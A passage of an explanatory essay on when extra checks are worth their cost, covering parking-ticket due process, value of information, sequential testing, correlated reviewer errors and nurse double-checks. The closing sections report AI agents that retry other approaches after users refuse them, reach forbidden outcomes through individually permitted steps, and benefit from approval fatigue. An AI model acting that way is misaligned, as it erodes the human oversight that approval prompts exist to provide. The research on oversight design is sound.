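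A cheaper check, such as questioning the police officer by telephone for ten minutes, might be worthwhile. At $35 an hour, the call would cost about $6 and would be justified if it prevented an error in 11% of hearings. Chicago's rules already saved money by letting the hearing officer summon the police officer when a case seemed to need it, so the city did not have to send one to every hearing. Posner relied on this power as a safeguard, and Eldridge had nothing like it before his benefits stopped.

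Posner gave no weight to the drivers' right to appeal to a court when he upheld the system. Filing the appeal cost $200, and the most a driver could win back was $100, so he called it an "illusory remedy."

### How often are the tickets wrong?

When a ten-minute call replaces a two-hour visit, the true error rate starts to matter. But statistics on parking appeals mostly record how often drivers win, not how often hearing officers wrongly rule against them.

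Drivers who appeal their tickets often win. *Uniform Enforcement or Personalized Law?* (Johnson, 2018) reports that drivers in the Chicago area won 510,234 of 813,286 appeals, or 63%, between 2012 and 2016. City officials quoted earlier in ABA Journal's *Chicago Parking Ticket a Tough Case* said that motorists won more than half of 275,000 appeals a year, and offered this as evidence that the system was fair. In London, according to *London tribunals are open for justice* (Moran, 2016), drivers won 13,572 of 27,696 parking appeals, or 49%, in 2015–16, including 5,803 that the authorities did not contest. Drivers won about 35% of the appeals that the authorities did contest.

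A 63% success rate shows that many contested tickets were wrong, or at least that the city could not back them up. Posner's 5% figure could still be right. If hearing officers wrongly rule against 5% of all drivers who appeal, about 13% of those who lose are innocent. Checking Posner's figure would require reinvestigating the cases that drivers lost.

Henricks, Poulos and colleagues (2022), in *475,106 Mistakes*, came closer to an independent measure by checking 3.6 million Chicago tickets from 2012 to 2018 against the city's own records. The tickets were of seven types whose validity depends on the place, the date or the weather. In 13.2% of cases, the restriction had not applied. Two-thirds of the wrong tickets were for blocking street cleaning when none was scheduled. A few of the other errors are less serious because the driver still owed a smaller fine. For example, a driver with an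 expired meter outside the central business district might have received the more expensive ticket meant for downtown.

Drivers contested 7% of the wrong tickets, so *Van Harken* was about how to improve hearings that the great majority of wrongly ticketed people never request. The London Weekly's *London issues over 9 million parking and traffic fines in 2024-25* reports that London officials attribute an appeal rate of 0.45% to accurate enforcement, although drivers won 49.4% of the appeals. The 7% figure also weakens the officials' inference. People may fail to appeal because the fine is not worth the trouble.

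Henricks and colleagues describe one driver who did contest a ticket, Mia Wills. She received a $100 ticket in June 2019 for parking in a school zone, four days after the school year had ended. She sent in photographs of the sign and a written explanation, but the hearing officer ruled against her. Taking the case further would have cost $367. The city agreed to drop the ticket only after a television station took up her story. Checking the school calendar would probably have helped her more than questioning the person who wrote the ticket.

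The same goes for the street-cleaning tickets. A computer could compare each one with the cleaning schedule before the city demanded payment, which would also help people who never appeal. Henricks and colleagues found that the city had collected $27.5 million from wrongly issued tickets, or more than $4.5 million a year. Nobody has published what such a comparison would cost, but its potential benefit is many times the $92,000 that Posner's figures imply for sending police officers to hearings, so the marginal rule can reject sending officers and still leave a strong case for the comparison.

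Marcus and Engstrom (2026), two law professors, argue that due process doctrine has concentrated on opportunities that only capable litigants can use. They are writing about civil courts, where many people have no lawyer and error rates are high. They want the doctrine to cover how courts design and supervise their procedures, so that decisions are accurate even for people who cannot make use of a hearing.

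### Who should do the weighing?

Powell wrote that when the officials who run a programme judge in good faith that its procedures are fair, courts must give that judgment "substantial weight". Vermeule (2016) goes further in *Deference and Due Process*. He observes that agencies already do most of the balancing under the Mathews test and that courts often defer to them, openly or not, and he wants judges to make this explicit. The agency would apply the same test, and a court would ask only whether the agency had a rational justification for the procedure it chose.

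His argument rests on what each institution can see. In passages quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Who Should Decide Procedural Fairness Questions?*, he points out that an agency has to plan for thousands of cases on a limited budget. Time spent on hearings is taken from other work, so the agency has to decide which errors do the most harm and where more checking would help most. A judge sees only one dispute about one procedure. He accepts that agencies will make mistakes, but says that judges who only dimly understand the programme will too. *Van Harken* gives him some support, because after the count of hearings, Posner introduced nearly every number with "suppose", though the city could have measured most of them.

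Vermeule makes an exception for agencies whose systematically skewed incentives lead them to overweight some factors or neglect others. This exception may be large. In *Adaptable Due Process*, Parkin (2012) argues that the 1996 federal welfare law gave agencies powerful new incentives to cut the number of recipients, while many of their safeguards remained almost identical to those of the 1970s. An agency that gains from having fewer recipients has a reason to underestimate wrongful cut-offs. Posner had a similar worry in 1973 about agencies that both prosecute and judge.

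Posner was less worried about the hearing officers in Chicago. The drivers complained that the city's director of revenue could dismiss the officers at will. Posner replied that the officers had no quotas and received no share of the fines, and that the mayor, who appointed the director, answered to drivers at elections. He contrasted this with an Ohio village where the mayor served as judge and fines supplied between a third and a half of the village's revenue.

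Later evidence suggests that revenue does affect enforcement in Chicago, at least on the street. Luh, Pyle and Reeves (2024) studied a sharp 2012 increase in the fine for failing to buy a vehicle registration. Police then increased ticketing in Black neighbourhoods relative to others, and differences in compliance did not explain the change. The researchers attribute it to the department's revenue incentives and to violations being easier to find there. Their working paper covers the officers who write tickets, so it doesn't show that hearing officers were biased, but it makes it harder to assume that a city gives a driver's $55 as much weight as its own.

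Administrative Law Matters objects that Vermeule too quickly dismisses a middle course, in which courts give weight to an agency's choice of procedure but make the final decision on whether it is fair. Some Canadian judges have tried this, but it has not produced clear law, and in 2015 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal called the result a "jurisprudential muddle". Uncertainty about how much weight to give may still be tolerable if the alternative is to accept any procedure an agency can rationally defend.

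Other critics reject deference on principle. *Chevron Bias* (2023) contends that judges who defer to an agency's reading of the law systematically favour one party to the case, usually the more powerful one. The article is about interpreting statutes, but the objection also applies to disputes over procedure, since an agency accused of providing too little is also a party. *Is Judicial Deference to Agency Fact Finding Unlawful* (2018) argues that federal courts should decide the facts afresh when an agency would take away core private rights to life, liberty or property. Benefits that exist only because a statute created them may fall outside that core, so the argument might do little to help someone in Eldridge's position.

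In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and to decide for themselves what the statute means. Vermeule (2024), writing while the case was pending, warned that full judicial review of agencies' legal interpretations could become both "intolerable and indispensable". Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the ruling and those that followed as an attempt to shrink government to a size that judges and Congress can understand. He also thinks that decades of courts reviewing procedure have left layers of requirements that slow agencies down without making them answerable to the public.

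*Loper Bright* removes one of the three lines of cases that Vermeule had relied on for his proposal about procedure, the one concerning deference to agencies' readings of procedural provisions in statutes. If a statute requires a "hearing" and an agency says that an exchange of letters is enough, a judge must now decide what the word means. The other two lines remain, because neither depends on deferring to an agency about the meaning of a statute. One is the due process cases, with the weight that Powell gave to officials' judgment. The other is *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 ruling that restrained judges from imposing their own procedures on agencies. *Loper Bright* also accepts that Congress can leave a matter to an agency's discretion, within limits that the courts enforce. The statute in Eldridge's case did so by giving the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare authority over the timing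 and content of the procedures. A court hearing the case today would still have to apply the Mathews test, and could still give the Secretary's choice substantial weight.

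## When can another check change what is done?

The Mathews test and the marginal version of the Hand formula both compare the burden of a check with the errors it would prevent. But a check prevents an error only if someone acts differently because of what it finds. In *Carroll Towing*, a warning from the bargee would not have prevented the collision, because nobody would have heeded it.

Decision theorists measure the benefit of a check by its value of information, which is the expected gain from learning the result before choosing an action. If every possible result would lead to the same action, that value is zero, even if the check removes a lot of uncertainty.

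### What a bidder should pay to know

Ronald Howard of Stanford University set out the theory in a 1966 article. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1967 sequel in which he returned to his main example. A company is bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. It doesn't know what the work will cost or what its lowest rival will bid. The cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1 million, and the rival's bid any amount from $0 to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which gives it an expected profit of about $281,000.

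Howard then asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant. Learning the rival's bid would be worth $281,000, because it would double the expected profit. The company would bid just below the rival, or stay out if the rival bid less than $500,000, the average cost of the work. But information can change what someone does and still be worth very little. If the company learned its own cost, its bid would move by as much as $250,000 in either direction, but its expected profit would rise by only about $10,000.

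These figures are averages over everything the clairvoyant might reveal. Howard calculated that learning the cost would make no difference to the profit with probability 19/32, and would leave the company worse off with probability 7/32. The company would be worse off if, for example, it learned that the work was cheap, lowered its bid, and won a contract it would have won at the higher price. The information was still worth buying at any price below about $10,000. Similarly, a false alarm that stops a correct payment doesn't show that the company was wrong to run the check.

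### The payment, checked once

Suppose the company about to send $5,000 can run an automated check for $2. The check is right 90% of the time, whether or not the payee's details are correct, so unlike the reviewers in the earlier example, it sometimes stops a correct payment. As before, the details are wrong in 5% of cases, and a wrong payment loses the whole $5,000. The company can also decline to pay, which costs it $100 in late fees and inconvenience. Without a check it should decline, because $100 is less than the $250 it would lose on average by sending the money.

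Out of 10,000 such payments, 500 have the wrong details and 9,500 have the right ones. The check clears 8,550 of the correct payments and 50 of the wrong ones. It raises an alarm on the other 950 correct payments and 450 wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same proportions:

Chance of an error after a clearance = (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.005 / 0.86 ≈ 0.58%

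Chance of an error after an alarm = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the alarms are false, even though the check is right 90% of the time, because correct payments are so much more common than wrong ones. The company should still decline after an alarm, since a 32% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $1,607. After a clearance, the expected loss from sending is only $29, so it should send. The check clears 86% of payments, which makes the total expected cost

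$2 + 0.86 × $29.07 + 0.14 × $100 = $2 + $25 + $14 = $41.

One check therefore lowers the expected cost from $100 to $41.

Now suppose that the company is going to send the money whatever the check finds. Its expected loss is $29 after a clearance and $1,607 after an alarm, and the average of the two is

0.86 × $29.07 + 0.14 × $1,607 = $25 + $225 = $250,

exactly what it was before. The company has spent $2 and gained nothing. Wang and colleagues show that this holds for any fixed action: on average, new evidence leaves its expected loss unchanged. A program that scored checks by how far they reduced the expected loss of one particular action would therefore never run any. It has to compare the best decision it could make without the check with the best decisions it could make after each result.

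This value covers only the current decision. An alarm that nobody acts on today might lead someone to correct the supplier's record before the next payment, and staff who know that payments are checked may enter the details more carefully. A company that drops a check because it never changes a decision could lose these benefits, so the company should count them separately.

### Send, check or decline

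Wang and colleagues prove that, as the loss from a wrong action rises, the best choice changes from acting without checking to checking, and then, above a second threshold, to declining without checking. The proof assumes that only one check is available, and that it is better than a coin toss and equally accurate whether the action is right or wrong. It also assumes that acting correctly brings no loss, and that everything else, including the chance of error and the losses from checking and declining, stays fixed.

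For the $2 check, the first threshold is about $356 and the second about $16,800.

| Loss if the payment is wrong | Cost of sending | Cost of checking once | Cost of declining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $15 | $17 | $100 | Send |
| $1,000 | $50 | $21 | $100 | Check |
| $2,000 | $100 | $26 | $100 | Check |
| $5,000 | $250 | $41 | $100 | Check |
| $10,000 | $500 | $66 | $100 | Check |
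| $20,000 | $1,000 | $102 | $100 | Decline |

The proof starts by finding the losses at which the check cannot change the decision. Let L be the loss from a wrong payment and D the cost of declining. Let P be the chance of an error before the check, and P(clear) and P(alarm) the chances after each result. If

L × P(alarm) ≤ D,

sending is the best choice even after an alarm. In the example this is true up to a loss of about $311. If

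L × P(clear) ≥ D,

declining is the best choice even after a clearance, which is true from $17,200 upwards. Outside these two limits the check is worth nothing, and even a $2 price is too much.

Between these two thresholds, the company sends after a clearance and declines after an alarm. The check's saving depends on what the company would have done without it. If the loss is below $2,000, the point at which L × P = D, the company would have sent the money. Stopping wrong payments then saves an average of 0.045 × L per payment, but the company also declines 14% of payments, at an average cost of $14 per payment. The net saving of 0.045 × L − $14 grows with the loss and equals the check's $2 price at a loss of $356.

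When the possible loss L is above $2,000, the company would decline the payment without a check, so the check helps by letting some payments through. The company avoids the $100 cost of declining in 86% of cases, which saves an average of $86 per payment, but it loses an average of 0.005 × L on wrong payments that pass the check. The net saving of $86 − 0.005 × L shrinks as the loss grows, and falls to $2 at $16,800. At a loss of $2,000, this saving and the one for smaller losses both reach their maximum of $76, so a check that costs more than $76 is never worth running.

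Checking more carefully as the stakes rise makes sense only up to a point. At the highest stakes, the check can't change the decision because its clearances are not reliable enough. A clearance leaves a 0.58% chance of error, which is easily tolerable on a $5,000 payment but means an expected loss of $116 on a $20,000 one. The company would decline the $20,000 payment whatever the result, so paying for a check would be a waste.

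A clearance from a perfect check removes the risk entirely, so it justifies sending a payment of any size. When the company would otherwise decline, the check saves (1 − P) × D, or $95, because the 95% of payments that are correct can go out. If the check costs less than $95, the company should run it however large the possible loss, so there is no upper threshold. If it costs $95 or more, it never saves more than it costs, even on a $1 million payment, because the company can always avoid the loss by declining for $100.

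That last figure looks odd because it comes from holding the cost of declining at $100 for every payment. A supplier owed $1 million will probably charge more than that for late payment. If declining instead costs 2% of the payment, which is still $100 on $5,000, the imperfect check is better than declining for every payment above about $164. The third range appears only if the harm from a wrong action can grow much faster than the cost of not acting. An AI agent about to delete a database may be in that position, since waiting might delay its work by an hour while a mistake could destroy the company's records.

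Wang and colleagues' result also leaves out the hard limits in their own system for AI agents, which blocks an action if its expected loss or its chance of serious harm is too high. Such limits can make a check worthwhile where costs alone would not. If the company refuses to send any payment with more than a 1% chance of error, it cannot send an unchecked payment. Even for a $300 payment, it will pay $2 for a check that might bring the chance below 1%, because its only alternative is to decline the payment, which costs $100.

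### A second check, and a third

Suppose the company can run more checks at $2 each, where each check is right 90% of the time and the checks are independent in both their false alarms and their missed errors. Rerunning the same program on the same record would not count as an independent check, because it would return the same answer.

Several results are easiest to follow as odds. Before any check, the odds that the details are wrong are 1 to 19. An alarm is nine times as likely if the details are wrong as if they are right (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine. A clearance divides them by nine, so an alarm and a clearance cancel out in either order.

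| Results so far | Chance of an error | Expected loss from sending $5,000 | Best choice with no more checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 81% | $4,050 | Decline |
| One alarm | 32% | $1,607 | Decline |
| None, or one of each | 5% | $250 | Decline |
| One clearance | 0.58% | $29 | Send |
| Two clearances | 0.065% | $3.25 | Send |
| Three clearances | 0.007% | $0.36 | Send |

After one clearance, the company could send the money at an expected cost of $29. If it runs a second check, there is an 89.5% chance of another clearance, after which it sends at an expected loss of $3.25. There is a 10.5% chance of an alarm, which takes the chance of error back to 5%, and the company declines. The expected cost is

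$2 + 0.895 × $3.25 + 0.105 × $100 ≈ $15,

so the second check is well worth $2.

After two clearances, a third check alone cannot change what the company does. An alarm would put the company back where it was after one clearance, with an expected loss of $29 from sending the money. That is less than the $100 cost of declining, so it would still send. The third check could pay for itself only if an alarm would prompt several more checks. If there is no limit on the number of those further checks, the third check lowers the expected cost from $3.25 to about $2.93.

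If the first check raises an alarm, no single further check can change the decision. A second check that cleared the payment would only bring the chance of error back to 5%, at which the company declines, and a second alarm would make declining even more clearly right. A company that considered checks one at a time would therefore stop here and pay the $100.

It would do better to plan for two. There is a 64% chance that the next check clears the payment, and from there another check lowers the expected cost from $100 to $41, as it did at the start. The expected cost of this plan is

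$2 + 0.64 × $41 + 0.36 × $100 ≈ $64.

The first of these checks is worth running only because the second may follow. To handle such cases, Wang and colleagues' program evaluates pairs of checks when no single check is worth its price. This can still miss a worthwhile plan. After two alarms, no pair of checks can change the decision, but a plan to run up to three lowers the expected cost from $100 to about $93.

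Before any results are in, the expected cost is $100 with no checks, $41 if the company may run one, $29 if it may run two, $19 if it may run three, and about $13 with no limit. Most of the savings come from the first check. The company seldom uses all the checks it is allowed, because it stops as soon as another one is not worth running.

### Two limits set in advance

Sequential testing means deciding after each result whether to continue. According to QuantEcon's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, it began with a naval officer's complaint during the Second World War. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, at perhaps 1,000, and counted how often each design did better. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see long before the end that one design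 was clearly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, who worked for a government statistics group at Columbia University, could not fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald.

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave a rule for deciding after each observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or take another observation. For the payment, the company can summarise the evidence as how many times more likely the results so far would be if the details were wrong than if they were right. This ratio starts at 1, and each alarm multiplies it by nine while each clearance divides it by nine. The company sets two limits before it begins checking. It declines the payment if the ratio reaches the upper limit, sends it if the ratio reaches the lower limit, and otherwise keeps checking.

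The limits depend on how often the company is willing to be wrong. Let f be the acceptable rate of false alarms for the whole procedure and m the acceptable rate of missed errors. Wald's approximate limits are

upper limit = (1 − m) / f

lower limit = m / (1 − f).

If the company accepts a 1% rate of each error, the limits are 99 and 1/99. Two more alarms than clearances give a ratio of 81, which is below the upper limit, and three more give 729. The company therefore declines when alarms lead by three and sends when clearances lead by three. It is wrong in about 0.14% of cases, well below 1%, because each result moves the ratio so far that it overshoots the limit. QuantEcon found a similar margin in a simulation with target error rates of 5% and 10%, where the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%.

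Because it can stop early, this procedure takes an average of 3.7 checks. A company that fixed the number in advance and went with the majority would need nine to be wrong as rarely. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for deciding between two specific hypotheses, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The limits above, like the payment calculation, assume that the observations are independent.

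The test does not determine how many errors are too many. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, left the investigator to decide which risks were acceptable. A company that knows its costs can decide this by calculating the value of information. For the $5,000 payment with unlimited checks at $2, the cheapest policy is to stop when either clearances or alarms lead by three, which happens to match the limits for 1% error rates. For a $50,000 payment, the company should send only once clearances lead by four, but should still decline once alarms lead by three. A loss ten times larger requires only a little more evidence because every extra clearance makes an error about nine times less likely.

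More independent checks also raise the payment size above which the company should decline outright, from $16,800 with one check to about $147,000 with two. On a $20,000 payment, a single check cannot change the decision, but two clear results would justify sending it. Planning for two checks lowers the expected cost from $100 to about $37. A company facing a large payment should therefore find out whether it has a second source of evidence before deciding how often to check.

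## How much does a second or third reviewer catch?

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will probably miss more than 1% together. Multiplying their miss rates to get 1% assumes that their misses are independent, as the earlier example with three reviewers did, but they usually are not. Subtle errors are more likely to get past the first reviewer, so the second will probably miss more than 10% of those that remain. Both reviewers may also rely on the same bad evidence, such as a forged invoice or an outdated list of suppliers. In either case they may share an error, meaning that both miss the same mistake for the same reason.

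### The misses that reviewers share

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment, since one flood can stop both a pump and its backup. Their common-cause model divides each pump's failures into those that would stop every pump at once and those that would stop only that pump.

Suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses are shared. Out of 100 wrong payments, each reviewer misses ten: three that every reviewer would miss, and seven because of lapses of their own. Together, two reviewers miss

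0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0349,

or about 3.5% of errors instead of 1%. For the $5,000 payment with a 5% chance of error and reviewers at $20 each, the costs become:

| Reviewers | Errors that all of them miss | Remaining error cost | Saved by the latest reviewer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $250.00 | – | $250.00 |
| 1 | 10% | $25.00 | $225.00 | $45.00 |
| 2 | 3.5% | $8.73 | $16.28 | $48.73 |
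| 3 | 3.0% | $7.59 | $1.14 | $67.59 |

The second reviewer now saves $16.28 instead of $22.50. That is less than the $20 the reviewer costs, so under the marginal rule the company should stop at one reviewer. No number of reviewers could bring the error cost below $7.50, because all of them would miss the same 3% of errors.

The 30% is an invented figure, but the second reviewer stops being worth $20 once the reviewers share more than about 12% of their misses. If they share 30%, a second reviewer is worthwhile only for payments above about $6,100, and a third only for payments above about $88,000.

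### Both approvals, or either one

These reviewers never stop a correct payment. Real ones do, and the result then depends on how the company combines their verdicts. Two economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two arrangements for approving projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes to the second reviewer only if the first approves it, and both must approve. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough. If each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability p, the chances of approval are

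hierarchy: p × p

polyarchy: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − p).

The polyarchy's chance of approving a project is higher than the hierarchy's by 2p(1 − p), whether the project is good or bad. Serial approval, as in the hierarchy, therefore misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms than parallel approval.

The $2 automated check shows how much this matters. It passes 10% of bad payments and flags 10% of good ones. Declining a payment still costs $100, and the company runs the second check only when the first hasn't settled whether to approve the payment.

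| Arrangement | Missed errors | False alarms | Expected cost, $1,000 payment | Expected cost, $5,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | $21 | $41 |
| Two, both must clear it | 1% | 19% | $27 | $29 |
| Two, either can clear it | 19% | 1% | $17 | $55 |

For the $5,000 payment, requiring both clearances saves $12 compared with a single check, while accepting either one is worse than a single check. For the $1,000 payment the order reverses, because requiring a second clearance adds an average of $8.55 per payment in false alarms and prevents only $4.50 in losses. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in an earlier version of their paper, thought the conditions favouring polyarchies more plausible. But they were comparing ways to run an economy, and for the $5,000 payment a wrong approval costs fifty times as much as a wrong refusal.

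A company can also create parallel approval by accident. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit AI agents to do, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. Each new request is another chance of approval. If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of requests that should be refused, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of approving at least one of ten is 65%.

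Committees fall between the two extremes. If two out of three checks must clear a payment, both error rates drop to 2.8%, but this requires running more checks. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that for a committee of fixed size, requiring more votes reduces bad approvals but also rejects more good projects. A larger committee with a suitable voting rule can do better, but it costs more. According to *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), enough decision makers who each did better than chance could decide perfectly if arranged properly, and only the cost prevents it. Shared errors would also prevent it, because no voting rule can catch a mistake that every member misses.

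### Nurses checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in 2026, measured how many planted errors this catches. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, preparing some medicines with one nurse checking and others with both checking separately. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%.

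If the nurses' misses had been independent, two checks would have caught about 89% of errors. In the common-cause model, the nurses would have to share roughly 60% of their misses to catch only 77.7%. The 60% figure probably overstates how many errors were hard for both, because some nurses also checked less well in pairs. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task.

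The benefit of a second check also varied with experience. Experienced nurses went from 63.2% to 82.5%, while early-career nurses went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, so a hospital might reasonably require them of only some pairs.

Evidence from working wards is thinner. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review led by Koyama, found 13 relevant studies, none of which measured harm to patients. In the largest trial, covering 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards, double-checking reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. Nurses had to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one recorded error. Between 1% and 4% of medication errors cause harm, so if the prevented errors were typical, preventing one injury took about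 29,000 to 116,000 double checks. The trial relied partly on staff reporting their own mistakes, so it probably missed many errors. Double-checking might also prevent rare catastrophes that such studies are unlikely to detect, according to the review.

A smaller simulation in the same review had 43 pairs of nurses. Nurses checking alone caught a wrong dose 9% of the time and a wrong drug 54% of the time. Nurses who double-checked caught the wrong drug every time, but the wrong dose only 33% of the time. However, the double-check group was giving insulin and the single-check group a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

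*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital + Healthcare article against compulsory double-checking, reports that errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase after the requirement was dropped for high-risk medicines. The finding covers 4,417 children over 40 months. Other improvements during that time could have hidden a small increase, but a large one would have been hard to miss.

These results are modest partly because a second signature doesn't guarantee a second check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, notes that many recorded double checks are "primed", meaning that one nurse tells the other what to expect. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Even checking the right step may not catch the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports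 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses went over the step containing the error together and did not notice it.

Second opinions can still work well. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, cites a simulation in which the second nurse used a checklist. Nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist did not tell them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomised trial in emergency departments, where regular cross-checking between two physicians reduced adverse events, mainly near misses. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events*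 explains that a single doctor usually manages these patients and has to decide quickly with incomplete information. A colleague may therefore be able to do more than recheck the work, by suggesting a diagnosis or a test.

### Why people stop looking

People reviewing a computer's work tend to accept its output instead of looking for evidence themselves, a habit called automation bias. Adding a second person may not help. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. Crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automated system had failed to flag, and to follow a wrong instruction that their other instruments contradicted.

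Governments nevertheless rely heavily on human reviewers. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight they are assigned. Some caseworkers, for example, confirm faulty benefits decisions. Green also warns that human oversight makes flawed algorithms look safe, and wants agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they depend on it.

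People do check more, though, when checking is easier or accuracy pays more. The original evidence for this comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as how often participants accepted the AI's wrong answers.

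When the mazes were easy, participants who saw an explanation of the AI's answer accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the answer. When the mazes were harder, the explanation reduced overreliance, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and so did paying participants more for correct answers. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. Anyone can check a proposed maze route by tracing it to see whether it hits a wall. A supplier's account number can't be verified just by looking at it, and an explanation of why the software chose it might be no easier to check than the number.

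Forcing people to think can also make them reject correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures such as making participants wait before seeing an explanation led them to reject more of an AI's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. In the payment example, reviewers would miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

The same weighing of effort against reward may explain social loafing. A careful reviewer working alone stops 90% of wrong payments. If a colleague who also catches 90% will check the same payments, the first reviewer's care changes the outcome only for the 10% that the colleague would miss, so the same effort stops a tenth as many wrong payments. If both reviewers respond by relaxing until each misses more than about 32% of errors, together they will catch fewer than one careful reviewer would alone, even if their errors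 are independent.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents may see hundreds of requests in a session, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer planted commands as the requests went on, an effect called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent could easily be wrong to treat them as a sign that its user wants fewer restrictions.

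Some users give up reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports only cover cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often users prevented it by refusing.

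People do not necessarily answer approval requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had an AI model do the reviewing. A third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

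The people with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they blocked fewer of the unwanted actions than either of the other groups. Their block rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then they usually approved the action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. These counts imply that the group blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, so the people who reviewed everything blocked about 60%.

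Fatigue cannot explain that gap, since the group with fewer requests did worse. Perhaps the people who set rules felt they had already made the important decisions. The groups differed in several ways at once, so the reason is unclear, but the result is evidence against assuming that people will review a shorter queue more carefully.

How much an extra reviewer catches also depends on what that reviewer sees. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a typical approval prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line. A second person reading the same line would probably share the first one's misunderstanding. Other mistakes do not appear in any single request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers agents that reach a forbidden result through steps that are each allowed. A third reviewer who cannot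 see the earlier steps has no better chance of catching this than the first. The paper proposes an approval screen that links the latest request to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

### A second reviewer worth paying for

For the $5,000 payment, a second reviewer at $20 was not worth hiring because 30% of the misses were shared. Having the second reviewer call the supplier on a known number should remove most of the shared misses, and if none remain, the second reviewer saves $22.50 again. Even a caller who misses 25% of errors, but independently of the first reviewer, saves $18.75, which is more than the $16.28 saved by someone who misses only 10% but reads the same invoice.

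Having each reviewer record an answer before seeing the other's removes another source of shared error. A nurse who has just heard a colleague say "ten milligrams" is more likely to read an unclear label as ten, and a junior nurse may not want to contradict a senior one. Recording answers separately takes longer, as the nurses' extra five minutes suggest, and it doesn't help when both reviewers would misread the label on their own.

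A company can measure how many misses its reviewers share by planting errors, sending the same ones to both reviewers, and counting how many get past both. Separate miss rates don't measure this overlap. Suppose the company plants 400 wrong payments over several months and each reviewer misses 40. If the misses are independent, about four will get past both reviewers. If 30% are shared, about 14 will. With only 40 planted errors, the company would expect zero or one to get past both in the first case and one or two in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the cases apart.

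Planted errors can also give reviewers more reason to check carefully, if the company rewards those who find them. Participants in the maze experiments became more careful when correct answers paid more. The planted payments have to resemble real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot little besides the plants. The company also has to block these payments at a later step, so that no money leaves if both reviewers approve one.

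## When should the check come before the action, and when after it?

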